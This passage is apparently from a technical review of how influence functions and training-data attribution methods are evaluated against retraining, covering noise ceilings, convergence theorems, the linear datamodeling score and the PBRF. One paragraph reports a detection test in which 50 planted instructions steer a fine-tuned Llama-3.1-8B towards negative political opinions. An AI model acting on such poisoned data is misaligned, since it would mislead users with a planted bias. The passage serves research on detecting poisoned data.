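This experiment also tested unrolled differentiation rather than influence functions, and unrolled differentiation is usually more accurate. On a conference poster, Mlodozeniec and colleagues nevertheless write that influence functions did badly at leave-one-out because earlier researchers used too few samples. They extend the result to influence functions because the two estimators' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with each other late in training on the concrete data. Even if that correlation and the 0.9 correlation between unrolled differentiation and retraining held for the same network and the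 same removals, the correlation between influence functions and retraining could be as low as 0.62. Too few samples also can't explain the errors that Basu, Pope and Feizi found on Iris, where retraining had almost no noise.

### Influence functions as the end point of training

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes a loss with a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove two theorems that lead to the same formula without this assumption. One of them starts from unrolled differentiation.

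Let s be the estimated shift in the weights from deleting example z, g the gradient of z at the current weights, H the curvature of the training loss there, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Averaged over the random choice of batches, one step of training changes s to

s − η (H s − g/n)

At the start of training, s is zero because the initial weights don't depend on the data. Each step adds a little of z's gradient, while the curvature pulls s back. If the weights settle at a minimum, H and g stop changing, and s can stop changing only when H s = g/n. The solution, s = H⁻¹g/n, is the influence function's estimate of the shift. The argument uses only the curvature around the minimum that this run reached, so it holds however many other minima the loss has.

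The theorem makes this precise for training with random batches, under several conditions:

- The learning rate must fall towards zero, but slowly enough that training doesn't stall on the way. A learning rate of 1/t at step t satisfies this.
- The loss must be smooth, the weights must stay bounded, and the run must end at a minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, s grows without limit.
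- The gradient of z must have no component in completely flat directions. Nothing would pull s back there, so it would keep growing.
- Curvature that isn't zero must not be arbitrarily close to zero, and training that starts near a minimum must converge to it quickly enough.

The limit is the influence function plus a leftover term, which lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of the run. For linear models such as logistic regression, this term is zero throughout training. In the neural networks that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested, the term barely affected the predicted outputs.

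### Influence functions as the best small shift

The other theorem assumes a Boltzmann distribution over the trained weights instead of following individual runs. The probability of weights θ is proportional to exp(−βR(θ)), where R is the training loss and β is the inverse of a temperature. As the temperature falls, the weights gather more closely around the lowest points of the loss. A version of stochastic gradient descent with added random noise produces this distribution if it runs for long enough.

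For a model with one weight θ and training loss ½hθ², the Boltzmann distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/(βh). If the loss on z is linear, gθ, removing z moves the mean to g/(nh) and leaves the variance unchanged. The influence function gives this shift, so adding it to the weight of every trained model turns the old distribution exactly into the new one.

With many weights and a more complicated loss, the match is only approximate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider every smooth rule that moves each model's weights slightly, depending on their current values. The best rules are those that bring the shifted distribution closest to the true one for a small enough change in the weight on z, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the best rules are those that agree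 with the influence function at the lowest points of the loss.

This theorem requires the loss on z to be the same at all the lowest points of the training loss. Suppose the training loss has two equally deep valleys and the loss on z is lower in one of them. Removing z makes the other valley slightly deeper, and near zero temperature almost all the models would move there. A rule that shifts each model slightly within its own valley can't reproduce that move.

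Ordinary training isn't at zero temperature, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Suppose half of all runs end in a valley where the test loss is 0.2 and half in one where it is 0.6. If removing z sends one run in 100 to the worse valley instead of the better one, this alone raises the expected test loss by 0.004. Influence functions estimate only the shifts within each valley, so averaging them over more seeds would not recover this increase. The high correlation in the concrete experiment suggests that such switching mattered little for that network, but larger networks might behave differently.

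### Where real training breaks the conditions

Real training stops after a fixed number of steps, often well before it has converged in every direction. Under plain gradient descent with the concrete network's learning rate of 0.03 and 580 steps, s reaches the influence function's value almost exactly in a direction with curvature 1, but only 1.7% of that value in a direction with curvature 0.001. The network actually used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and would raise the 1.7% to about 16%.

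Stopping early therefore works like damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives this for a common way of calculating the inverse Hessian, which has the same form as the update for s above. Stopping after J steps of size α is roughly equivalent to adding damping of 1/(αJ). For the concrete network without momentum, that is about 0.057. Adding it to a curvature of 0.001 reduces the inverse from 1,000 to about 17. A moderately damped influence function may thus describe a short training run better than the undamped formula in the theorem does.

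The amount of damping matters because nearly flat directions can contain much of the signal. Wang and colleagues found that influence functions predicted retraining results considerably worse when computed using only the high-curvature directions. Trained networks have many directions with curvature close to zero, a case the curvature condition excludes.

Other conditions also fail. Many networks use units with a kink, so their loss isn't smooth, although the concrete network used smooth units. With the usual classification loss and no weight decay, a network that classifies all its training examples correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger, so it never reaches a minimum. Koh and Liang's small convolutional network still had negative curvature after 500,000 steps. Stochastic gradient descent at best approximately samples a Boltzmann distribution.

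When a condition fails, the formula may still be useful, but the theorems no longer guarantee it. They also don't directly compare influence functions with retraining. The theorem about unrolled differentiation shows that two estimators converge to each other, but both could be wrong if the trained weights don't depend smoothly on how heavily z is weighted.

### Fifty seeds on a language model

*LoRIF* tests influence functions themselves against averaged retraining. The model is GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 1,024 text sequences from Wikipedia and tested on 487 others. The experiment removes 50 randomly chosen training sequences, one at a time, and uses 50 paired seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. It averages both the measured effects and the influence scores over the seeds, then calculates the Spearman correlation between them across the 50 removed sequences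 for each test sequence.

The two estimators, LoGRA and LoRIF, compress gradients with random projections and use a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. LoRIF stores the projected gradients more compactly, so its projections can keep more dimensions.

| Estimator | Average Spearman correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |

Both correlations are clearly above zero, but the confidence intervals are too narrow. They account for the choice of test sequences but not the choice of the 50 removed sequences, which are the same for every test sequence.

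*LoRIF* doesn't report the noise ceiling or the correlation for a single seed, so it isn't clear how much the averaging helped. The table below uses the attenuation formula to give a range of possibilities for LoRIF's score of 0.40, treating the rank correlation as a Pearson correlation. The last column is the score that the same averaged estimates would get against the effects from a single seed.

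| λ for one seed | Ceiling with 50 seeds | LoRIF's true correlation | Expected score with one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

So a score of 0.40 could come from a mediocre estimator or an excellent one. λ can't be much above 270, because the ceiling would then be below the score. Splitting the 50 seeds into two sets of 25 and correlating the two sets of average effects would have shown which it was, without any more training.

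The last column also shows that LoRIF's result is consistent with the low scores from one-run tests. Basu, Pope and Feizi's correlations on ImageNet were below 0.15, and the expected score for one seed is near or below that in every row of the table. Influence functions might still have done poorly on ImageNet with more seeds, because one sequence among 1,024 has far more weight than one photograph among 1.2 million, and the LoRIF runs were short and paired. The test also left out EK-FAC, a slower method that scored higher than both estimators when *LoRIF* removed half of the training data instead of one sequence.

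### The expected effect as an average treatment effect

The LoRIF test measures a quantity much like the average treatment effect in medicine. Each seed corresponds to a patient, and removing z corresponds to the treatment. Each seed has two possible outcomes, the test loss with z and the test loss without it. The difference between them is the run-specific effect, and the average of that difference over seeds is the expected effect.

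A clinical trial compares groups of patients because no patient can be observed both treated and untreated. With paired seeds, a machine-learning researcher can observe both outcomes by training twice from the same seed, once with the example and once without it. The ImageNet test left out 50 examples and retrained once for each, which is like giving each of 50 treatments to a single patient.

A retraining test measures an average over a particular population of training runs. A result from runs with fixed initial weights may not hold for other runs, so a benchmark should state which random choices it varies, and the influence scores should be averages over the same kind of runs. The population also depends on the training procedure, so an effect measured over 384 training steps may differ from one measured over a million.

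Paired runs can also reveal effects that cancel out in the average. If removing z raises the test loss by 0.1 in half of the runs and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the expected effect is zero, but the differences between paired runs vary far more than they would if z had no effect in any run.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues define a training example's influence using an experiment much like a randomised trial. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to delete the example, trains a model, and asks someone to work out from the test loss whether the example was there. The easier this is, the more influence the example has. The guesser can wrongly conclude that the example was deleted, or miss a real deletion. Making fewer errors of one kind means making more of the other, and the curve of the best achievable pairs of error rates describes the example's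 influence. Privacy researchers use the same curve to measure how much a model reveals about whether its training data included a particular person's record.

Two such curves can cross, so they don't always rank examples. Panda and colleagues deal with this by proving a result similar to the central limit theorem. Training consists of many small, similar steps, and as their number grows, the curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with the same spread. A single number μ, the distance between their averages in standard deviations, then describes the whole curve:

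μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-alarm rate) − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, μ is about 2.5. If removing an example shifts the test loss by only 1% of its standard deviation between seeds, μ is 0.01. The guesser who accepts 5% false alarms would then detect the deletion only about 5.1% of the time.

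When removing one example barely changes the standard deviation, μ is the expected effect divided by the same number for every example, so ranking examples by μ gives the same order as ranking them by expected effect. A well-averaged LOO benchmark would therefore also test estimates of μ.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without each example. Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, estimates it from one run and an auxiliary model. After each of 100 epochs, it calculates how well the test example's gradient lines up with the average gradient of each of two random batches, one that includes the training example and one that excludes it. It subtracts the auxiliary model's values to remove trends over training. This gives two lists of 100 numbers. The algorithm tries every threshold for telling the lists apart and keeps the μ with the largest magnitude.

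This procedure departs from the definition because both models train on all the data, so neither list comes from a model that never saw the example. The lists also vary between epochs and batches of one run rather than between seeds.

Keeping the largest μ biases the estimate away from zero. Suppose the two lists come from the same distribution and, at some high threshold, one number in the first list and three in the second exceed it by chance. The formula then gives a μ of about 0.45 for an example with no influence.

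### What f-INE's lower variability shows

Panda and colleagues compared f-INE with LESS, a method that averages gradient similarity over the course of training, on a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the model with three seeds and divided the standard deviation of each example's scores by the size of their average. Over the whole dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE, whose scores they describe as less sensitive to training randomness.

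The result suggests that f-INE's scores vary less across training runs, which helps anyone who has to act on them. But three seeds give only a rough standard deviation, and the ratio depends on how far the scores are from zero. For example, scores of −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 from three seeds have a ratio of 2. Adding 0.1 to every score lowers it to 0.18 without changing the ranking of examples in any run. Gradient similarities often average close to zero, so some of LESS's disadvantage may come from the choice of measure.

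As with Grad-Cos, lower variability doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Panda and colleagues never compared f-INE with LOO retraining. Instead, they tested whether it could find bad data they had planted. On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE found the mislabelled images about as well as TracIn and better than influence functions. In the language-model test, they added 50 instructions that nudged the model towards negative opinions of Joe Biden. f-INE ranked more than 60% of these in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS.

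The scores for one planted instruction suggest why f-INE did better. LESS scored it 0.04, because its average similarity to the test example was about the same whether or not the batch included it. f-INE scored it 2.64, because a few similarity values were far outside the usual range. Sensitivity to such outliers helps find unusual data, but it could also give a high score to an example whose removal would hardly change the model. Only retraining without the example, over enough seeds, would show whether its removal matters.

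## Tests that remove many examples at once

Measuring the effect of one example takes many training runs because the effect is tiny compared with the retraining noise. Removing thousands of examples at once makes the effect larger, while the noise stays about the same. The standard test of influence estimators now works this way. Its noise is also small enough to measure, so researchers can work out how much of an influence function's low score comes from the benchmark.

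### Why a larger removal gives a stronger signal

Suppose that effects add up, so that removing a group of examples changes the model's output by the sum of their individual effects. Now train models on random halves of n training examples. An example with effect w is in half of the subsets and missing from the rest, so it adds w²/4 to the variance of the output between subsets. Every half has the same size, so the average effect cancels and only the spread of the effects counts:

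spread across random halves = (√n / 2) × spread of single effects

For n = 50,000, the spread is 112 times as large and the variance is 12,500 times as large, so the noise-to-signal ratio λ is 12,500 times smaller if the noise doesn't change.

The effects of individual training examples add up only approximately. The blog post *law4 scores* reports that they added up very accurately in a CIFAR-10 experiment where the training set was the first 40,000 images plus a random subset of the last 10,000. Removing half of the data is a bigger change than adding or leaving out some of those 10,000 images.

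An influence function describes an infinitesimal change, but it can still be useful for predicting the effect of removing many examples if the test measures correlation. In the earlier example, the estimated shift in the mean from removing one of the five numbers was a fifth too small. Similarly, the estimate for removing a random half of the examples is about half the true size, because the remaining examples supply only half of the curvature. This factor is nearly the same for every random half, so it has little effect on a correlation.

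The effect of removing a group of similar examples is harder to predict than the effect of removing a random group. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed 1,700 groups from each of five datasets. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and most were chosen to be as disruptive as possible. The Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small. The models were all logistic regressions, which have a single minimum and no retraining noise. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the correlation breaks down, so their results don't guarantee that influence functions will rank groups well for neural networks.

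### Estimating single effects from random subsets

Feldman and Zhang used random subsets to measure the effects of single examples. They trained each model on a random part of the data, then compared the average output of the models trained on an example with the average output of the models trained without it. Every model therefore provides information about every training example. Measuring all n effects with a standard deviation of s takes about n/s² models when leaving out one example at a time, but only about 1/s² with random subsets, regardless of n.

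*law4 scores* gives a formula for the accuracy of such an estimate. With M random subsets and K training runs on each, where every image under study has an even chance of being in a subset,

variance of one estimated effect = (1/M) × (sum of the other squared effects + 4σ²/K)

where σ² is the variance of the retraining noise. The other effects appear because the other images also come and go between subsets. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the squared effects summed to 0.0184 and σ² was 0.238. With one run per subset, retraining noise therefore contributes 0.95 to the bracket and all the other images together only 0.02.

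The post's plan was to use 10 million training runs, 50 for each subset. The estimated effects would then have a correlation of about 0.95 with the true ones, according to the formula. Reaching the same accuracy by leaving out one image at a time would take about 1.3 million runs per image, or 13 billion in total.

In *How Many Trained Neural Networks Are Needed for Influence Estimation*, Doubov, Cao and colleagues (2022) examined how the number of models affects Feldman and Zhang's method. They concluded that the method needs many models, but that the exact number is hard to determine because it depends on training randomness and on how difficult the test example is.

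The run-count formula from earlier, 8σ²/δ², helps explain why difficulty matters. If the output is whether the model answers correctly, its variance σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. Detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes about 800 models with the example and 800 without it when p is 0.5, but about 150 of each when p is 0.95.

The results also depend on the size of the subsets. *Datamodels* (2022), which fits a linear model to predict the output from the list of examples in a subset, found that smaller subsets bring out the influence of large groups of examples, and larger subsets the influence of small groups. Suppose a network recognises a test photograph as long as its training data include at least one of ten similar photographs. A random half of the data lacks all ten only once in 1,024 draws, so the output hardly ever changes. A random tenth lacks all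 ten about a third of the time. A subsampled estimate therefore measures an example's effect within a smaller training set, which can differ from its effect in the full one.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned random subsets into a benchmark called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It tests whether an estimator's scores, added together, predict which subsets produce a high output on a test example. Their usual settings were:

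1. Draw 100 random halves of the training data.
2. Train five models with different seeds on each half, for 500 runs in total.
3. For one test example, average the outputs of the five models from each half. This gives 100 measured outputs.
4. For each half, add up the estimator's scores for the examples it contains. This gives 100 predictions.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs.
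6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 2,000 test examples and average the correlations.

For classifiers, the output is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model assigns to that class. The same 500 models work for every test example and estimator, so testing another estimator requires no more retraining.

*Daunce* (2025) uses 2,000 halves and 10,000 test examples. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* keeps the 100 halves but uses 5 seeds for language tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for small regression tasks. The paper reports that the scores of several estimators improved with more seeds, as the attenuation formula predicts.

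A leave-one-out (LOO) test is a special case of LDS in which each subset lacks only one example. The same paper compared estimators across a range of subset sizes. The ranking of the estimators mostly stayed the same, but all their LDS scores fell sharply when only one example was missing. A linear approximation should be most accurate for such a small change, and each estimator's influence scores were the same in every test. This is good evidence that noise in the LOO benchmark caused the drop, rather than worse estimates.

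### How noisy the standard benchmarks are

To measure this noise, Vary and colleagues trained 28,000 models on random halves of three datasets. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from random weights, with 40 seeds for each of 300 halves. They also fine-tuned two language models, BERT on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, and GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each language model, they used 400 halves and 20 seeds per half.

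The table gives the median λ over the test examples and the noise ceilings that follow from it.

| Benchmark | λ for random halves | Ceiling, one run per half | Ceiling, five runs per half | Runs per half for a ceiling of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 32 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 2 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 4 |

These are ceilings for Pearson correlation. For Spearman correlation, the five-run ceiling is about 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and almost unchanged for the language models.

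CIFAR-10 is probably the noisiest benchmark because its networks start from different random weights, whereas the language models start from the same pretrained weights. With the usual five seeds, noise lowers every CIFAR-10 score by nearly a quarter but has little effect on the language models' scores.

Vary and colleagues also scored influence functions that used EK-FAC, a common approximation of the curvature matrix, on WikiText-2. Averaged over ten models, the estimates had an LDS of 0.464 with five seeds per half. Correcting for the remaining noise raises this only to about 0.48, so the rest of the gap to a perfect score must come from errors in the estimates or from non-additive effects, which no sum of individual scores can capture. The estimates can be improved, since Wang and colleagues obtained higher LDS values by calculating the inverse Hessian more accurately.

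On CIFAR-10, with λ = 3.43 and five seeds, the same LDS of 0.464 would correspond to about 0.61 without noise. Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable until researchers correct each one for its own noise.

### Getting the same answer from fewer runs

Vary and colleagues' correction needs as few as two seeds per half, because it subtracts the noise from the variance of the measured effects instead of averaging it away. Suppose the true effects have variance 1 and the noise has variance 3.43, which is the ratio on CIFAR-10. Averages of two seeds then have a variance of about 2.7. If an estimator's correlation with the true effects is 0.5, its correlation with these averages is about 0.30. Subtracting the remaining noise variance of about 1.7 leaves 1, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.5. The subtraction is much safer here than in tests that remove single examples, because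 the noise is only somewhat larger than the signal.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary averaging still gave scores that were too low with 20 seeds per half, while the correction came much closer with two. Researchers may want the five-seed score to compare with published ones. They can estimate it from two seeds by calculating the noise-free correlation and then applying the attenuation expected with five seeds. Vary and colleagues found that this estimate matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer training runs.

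Using few subsets also lowers the score on average, even without any retraining noise. A subset's rank among ten others is only a rough guide to its rank among all possible subsets, and this roughness weakens the rank correlation. With M subsets, the average error of the Spearman correlation is

3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33. The error is then about −0.004 with 100 subsets, −0.04 with 10 and −0.09 with four.

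Averaging over 2,000 test examples doesn't remove this error, because it has the same sign for nearly all of them. Vary and colleagues remove it with a formula that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948. With the correction, 32 subsets were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets were enough to estimate the LDS of one estimator to within about 3%. They measured accuracy against the score from 300 subsets on the same 2,000 test images. Four subsets are enough only because the score is averaged over so many test images.

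### A rough estimate for single removals

The noise on CIFAR-10 also gives an idea of how hard an LOO test would be there. If the effects of removing images are additive and the noise stays the same, λ for single images is 12,500 times λ for random halves, or about 43,000. With one training run per removed image, a perfect estimator would have a correlation of about 0.005 with the measured effects. Raising that correlation to 0.5 would take about 14,000 runs per image.

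This rough calculation is probably too optimistic. It comes from networks trained on 25,000 images, and λ grows roughly as n², so λ would be four times as large for the full 50,000 images, or about 170,000.

The measurements in *law4 scores* are a useful check because they don't come from random halves of the whole dataset. The noise variance of 0.238 and the sum of 0.0184 over 10,000 images give a λ of about 129,000 for single images. The networks in that experiment trained on about 45,000 images on average, and scaling Vary and colleagues' figure to that size gives 139,000. The close match is partly luck, since the two experiments differ in training procedure, measured output and averaging over test images.

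Both figures are for randomly picked training images and networks trained from scratch, so they don't apply directly to Basu, Pope and Feizi's tests, which removed the images with the highest scores and continued training from the existing weights.

The same method narrows the range of plausible true correlations for the LOO result in *LoRIF*, where influence scores and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 across 50 seeds. WikiText-2 contains 4,656 pieces of text, so its λ of 0.39 for random halves corresponds to about 450 for single pieces in a training set of 2,328. Scaled to the 1,024 sequences in *LoRIF*, λ is about 90. The ceiling with 50 seeds would then be 0.60, and the true correlation about 0.66. Both experiments fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, but the *LoRIF* runs were shorter and had no dropout, so their noise was probably lower, which would put the true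 correlation below 0.66. A reasonable guess is between 0.4 and 0.65, well below the 0.89 that the measured correlation alone could not rule out.

### What a high LDS leaves out

LDS measures how well an estimator predicts a model's output when a random half of the training data is removed. Many users instead want to find, for example, the ten training examples that matter most for one prediction, and an estimator can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. Suppose that 49,990 of 50,000 training examples have effects with a standard deviation of 1, and the other ten each have an effect of 10. Those ten contribute only 2% of the variance in output between random halves. An estimator that is right about all the other examples but gives the top ten a score of zero would have a correlation of 0.99 with the true outputs, while one that scores the top ten exactly and everything else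 as zero would get 0.14.

Real effects are often more concentrated than this. Park and colleagues found that setting all but the largest scores to zero improved the LDS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on two binary classification tasks. They suggest that with more classes, each prediction depends on fewer examples. LDS should therefore be most mismatched with a search for the top examples on tasks where each prediction depends a little on very many examples.

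LDS also can't measure how well a method predicts joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where a model learns a behaviour only if it trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. The four groups play equivalent roles, so a fair score gives each the same value. Groups 1 and 2 then have the same total score as groups 1 and 3, but the model learns the behaviour only from the second pair. The paper concludes that LDS is not enough on its own to judge methods that model such interactions.

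LDS averages over seeds, so it can also underrate methods that explain a single training run. One example is the method in *ExPLAIND* (2025), which divides one model's predictions among its training examples.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Researchers can test the top of the ranking by removing the examples that an estimator scores as most helpful and retraining. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* starts with 100 test examples that models trained on all the data classified correctly with each of five seeds. For each test example, it removes the k highest-scoring training examples, retrains with three seeds and checks whether the average result is now wrong. It tries six increasing values of k and reports the share of test examples that have changed to a wrong answer by each value. An estimator does better if removing fewer of its top-ranked examples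 changes more answers. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes the same idea as a brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the prediction changes.

Three seeds can be enough because the removed examples all shift the output in the same direction. In the *law4 scores* experiment, the typical effect of one image was about 0.0014 and the standard deviation of the noise was 0.49. Removing 100 random images would shift the output by about 0.014, far too little to detect. If an estimator found 100 images that each had three times the typical effect in the same direction, removing them would shift the output by about 0.4. The noise in an average of three runs is about 0.28, and averaging over 100 test examples reduces it further.

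This test handles redundancy better than leaving out one example at a time, because it removes near-identical examples together if the estimator ranks them all highly. However, it requires more training, because each estimator picks different examples to remove. With 100 test examples, six values of k and three seeds, each estimator needs up to 1,800 runs of its own. The standard LDS uses the same 500 runs for any number of estimators.

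The test also doesn't assess how well influence scores identify harmful examples, order the middle of the ranking or estimate the size of any effect. An estimator that only finds training images resembling the test image could also do fairly well, since those images often support the prediction. The paper includes a baseline that removes random images of the same class, which rules out an estimator that only recognises the class but not one that finds similar images within it.

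LDS and removal tests can disagree about which estimator is best. In the paper that introduced SOURCE, an estimator that approximates unrolled differentiation from a few saved checkpoints, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every standard task except CIFAR-10 when scores were averaged over ten models. Yet on CIFAR-10, it was better than the other estimators at identifying examples whose removal changed predictions. Retraining noise probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because it lowers every estimator's LDS by about the same factor. The simplest explanation is that SOURCE is better at ranking the most influential examples than at ranking the whole dataset, although the removal test used only 100 test images.

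Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of test usually agree. *LoRIF* reports a strong correlation between LDS and the tail-patch score, which measures how much more likely the test text becomes after a little extra training on the top-ranked examples. The correlation is across versions of closely related estimators, which probably improve or worsen on both tests together.

There is also a theoretical reason an estimator with large errors might still find the right examples. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced alongside LDS, treats the network as a linear model of its gradients and compresses those gradients with random projections. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that the linear approximation introduces substantial errors but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy this separation.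 The proofs cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most of the networks in these benchmarks.

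## Errors that remain when noise is controlled

Retraining noise doesn't explain all of an influence function's low score. On WikiText-2, EK-FAC influence functions reach only about 0.48 even after the correction for noise. Researchers can isolate the estimator's share of such a gap in three ways:

- They can fix every random choice in training, so that the retrained models differ only in their data.
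- They can keep the same retrained models and change only the estimator. Noise lowers both scores by about the same factor, so a higher score means better predictions.
- They can divide a score by the noise ceiling. Whatever is still missing comes from the estimator or from effects that don't add up.

Fixing the random choices in training also changes the benchmark's target from the expected effect across runs to the effect in one particular run, so a low score without noise may come from this change in target rather than from an error in the influence estimate.

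### Five steps from retraining to the formula

Bae and colleagues measured the distance between leave-one-out (LOO) retraining and the influence estimate by changing one thing at a time. They trained a network, deleted one of 20 randomly chosen training examples, and retrained from the original initial weights. From there, they took five steps to the influence estimate:

1. Warm start: retrain from the trained weights instead of the initial ones.
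2. Proximity: add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, which is what damping implies.
3. Non-convergence: replace the training loss with one that the trained weights already minimise.
4. Linearization: replace the network and the loss with local approximations.
5. Solver: replace the exact solution with LiSSA, the stochastic method that Koh and Liang used to approximate the inverse Hessian.

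The table gives the size of each step, measured as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. Outputs have different scales in different networks, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Network and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
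| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.40 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| VGG-13, MNIST | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, news text | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

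In the neural networks, almost all of the distance comes from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence steps. On CIFAR-10, the proximity and non-convergence steps ranged from 2.9 to 6.5 across the four convolutional networks, while linearization and the solver added at most 0.07. Bae and colleagues call the three large terms gaps instead of errors because each is the difference between the solutions to two different problems.

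The table doesn't show how much each step lowers the correlation. When training stops early, much of the non-convergence gap comes from the extra training. That training probably changes the outputs in nearly the same way whichever example is missing, so it should hardly lower the correlation.

The warm-start gap probably also includes retraining noise. The retraining runs used the same initial weights and batch order as the original run, but Summers and Dinneen's networks diverged after a much smaller change than deleting an example. AlexNet had almost no proximity or non-convergence gap, so further training hardly changed its outputs. Yet deleting one of about 6,000 digits at the start of training changed them by 13.4, which is unlikely to be the effect of that digit alone. Bae and colleagues describe no control run that made a tiny change without deleting an example, so their warm-start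 gap doesn't separate the difference in target from instability.

### The quantity that the formula estimates

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate the solution of a modified training problem, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let Dᵢ(θ) measure how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the trained network's prediction. The PBRF is the set of weights θ that minimises

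(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (γ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data where they are, as if the network were training on its own predictions instead of the true labels. The second raises the loss on the deleted example z, and the third keeps the weights near their trained values θ̂. Without the second term, θ̂ is already the minimum, so further training changes nothing even if the original run stopped early. At θ̂, the curvature of the first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the damped influence formula is the exact derivative of the PBRF with respect to the weight on z. *Steering by Influence* (2026) and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) both interpret the formula this way.

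On a tenth of MNIST, influence estimates for five networks had Pearson correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, −0.28 to 0.51 with warm-start retraining, and −0.55 to 0.45 with training from scratch. With only 20 removed examples, correlations up to about 0.44 in either direction are consistent with no relationship, so most of the retraining correlations can't be distinguished from zero. The Pearson correlations with the PBRF are clearly high, although LeNet's Spearman correlation with it was only 0.52.

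A close match with the PBRF mainly shows that the linear approximation and the solver work. The PBRF includes the formula's own damping and its use of the trained network as the reference point, so a match can't test whether those choices suit the user's purpose. Bae and colleagues tested one purpose, finding mislabelled data. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set, then inspected the images in order of each one's effect on its own loss under the PBRF. Checking the first 20% found more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions also did much better than random checking.

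An experiment in the appendix to Bae and colleagues' paper is stronger evidence for the formula because it uses the real training loss. They continued training twice from the trained weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and added the difference between the two sets of weights to the trained weights. This removes most of the effect of the extra training. The Pearson correlation with the influence estimates rose for four fully connected networks.

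| Dataset | Ordinary warm start | Extra training subtracted | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

So influence functions did track the effect of removing an example on these networks, and ordinary warm-start retraining partly hid it.

According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, Bae and colleagues claim that earlier researchers asked the wrong question when they compared influence functions with leave-one-out (LOO) retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the main reply, with theorems that link influence functions to the expected effect once training converges. The two views are compatible, because the non-convergence gap shrank when Bae and colleagues trained their networks for longer.

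The views differ on why scores against training from scratch are low, and noise is a serious alternative explanation. Bae and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 on the concrete data with one run per removed example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a correlation near zero on this dataset until they averaged over hundreds of seeds, although they used a deeper network and a different estimator. A correlation near zero in a one-run test is therefore weak evidence that the estimator has a different target.

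### Fixing every random choice

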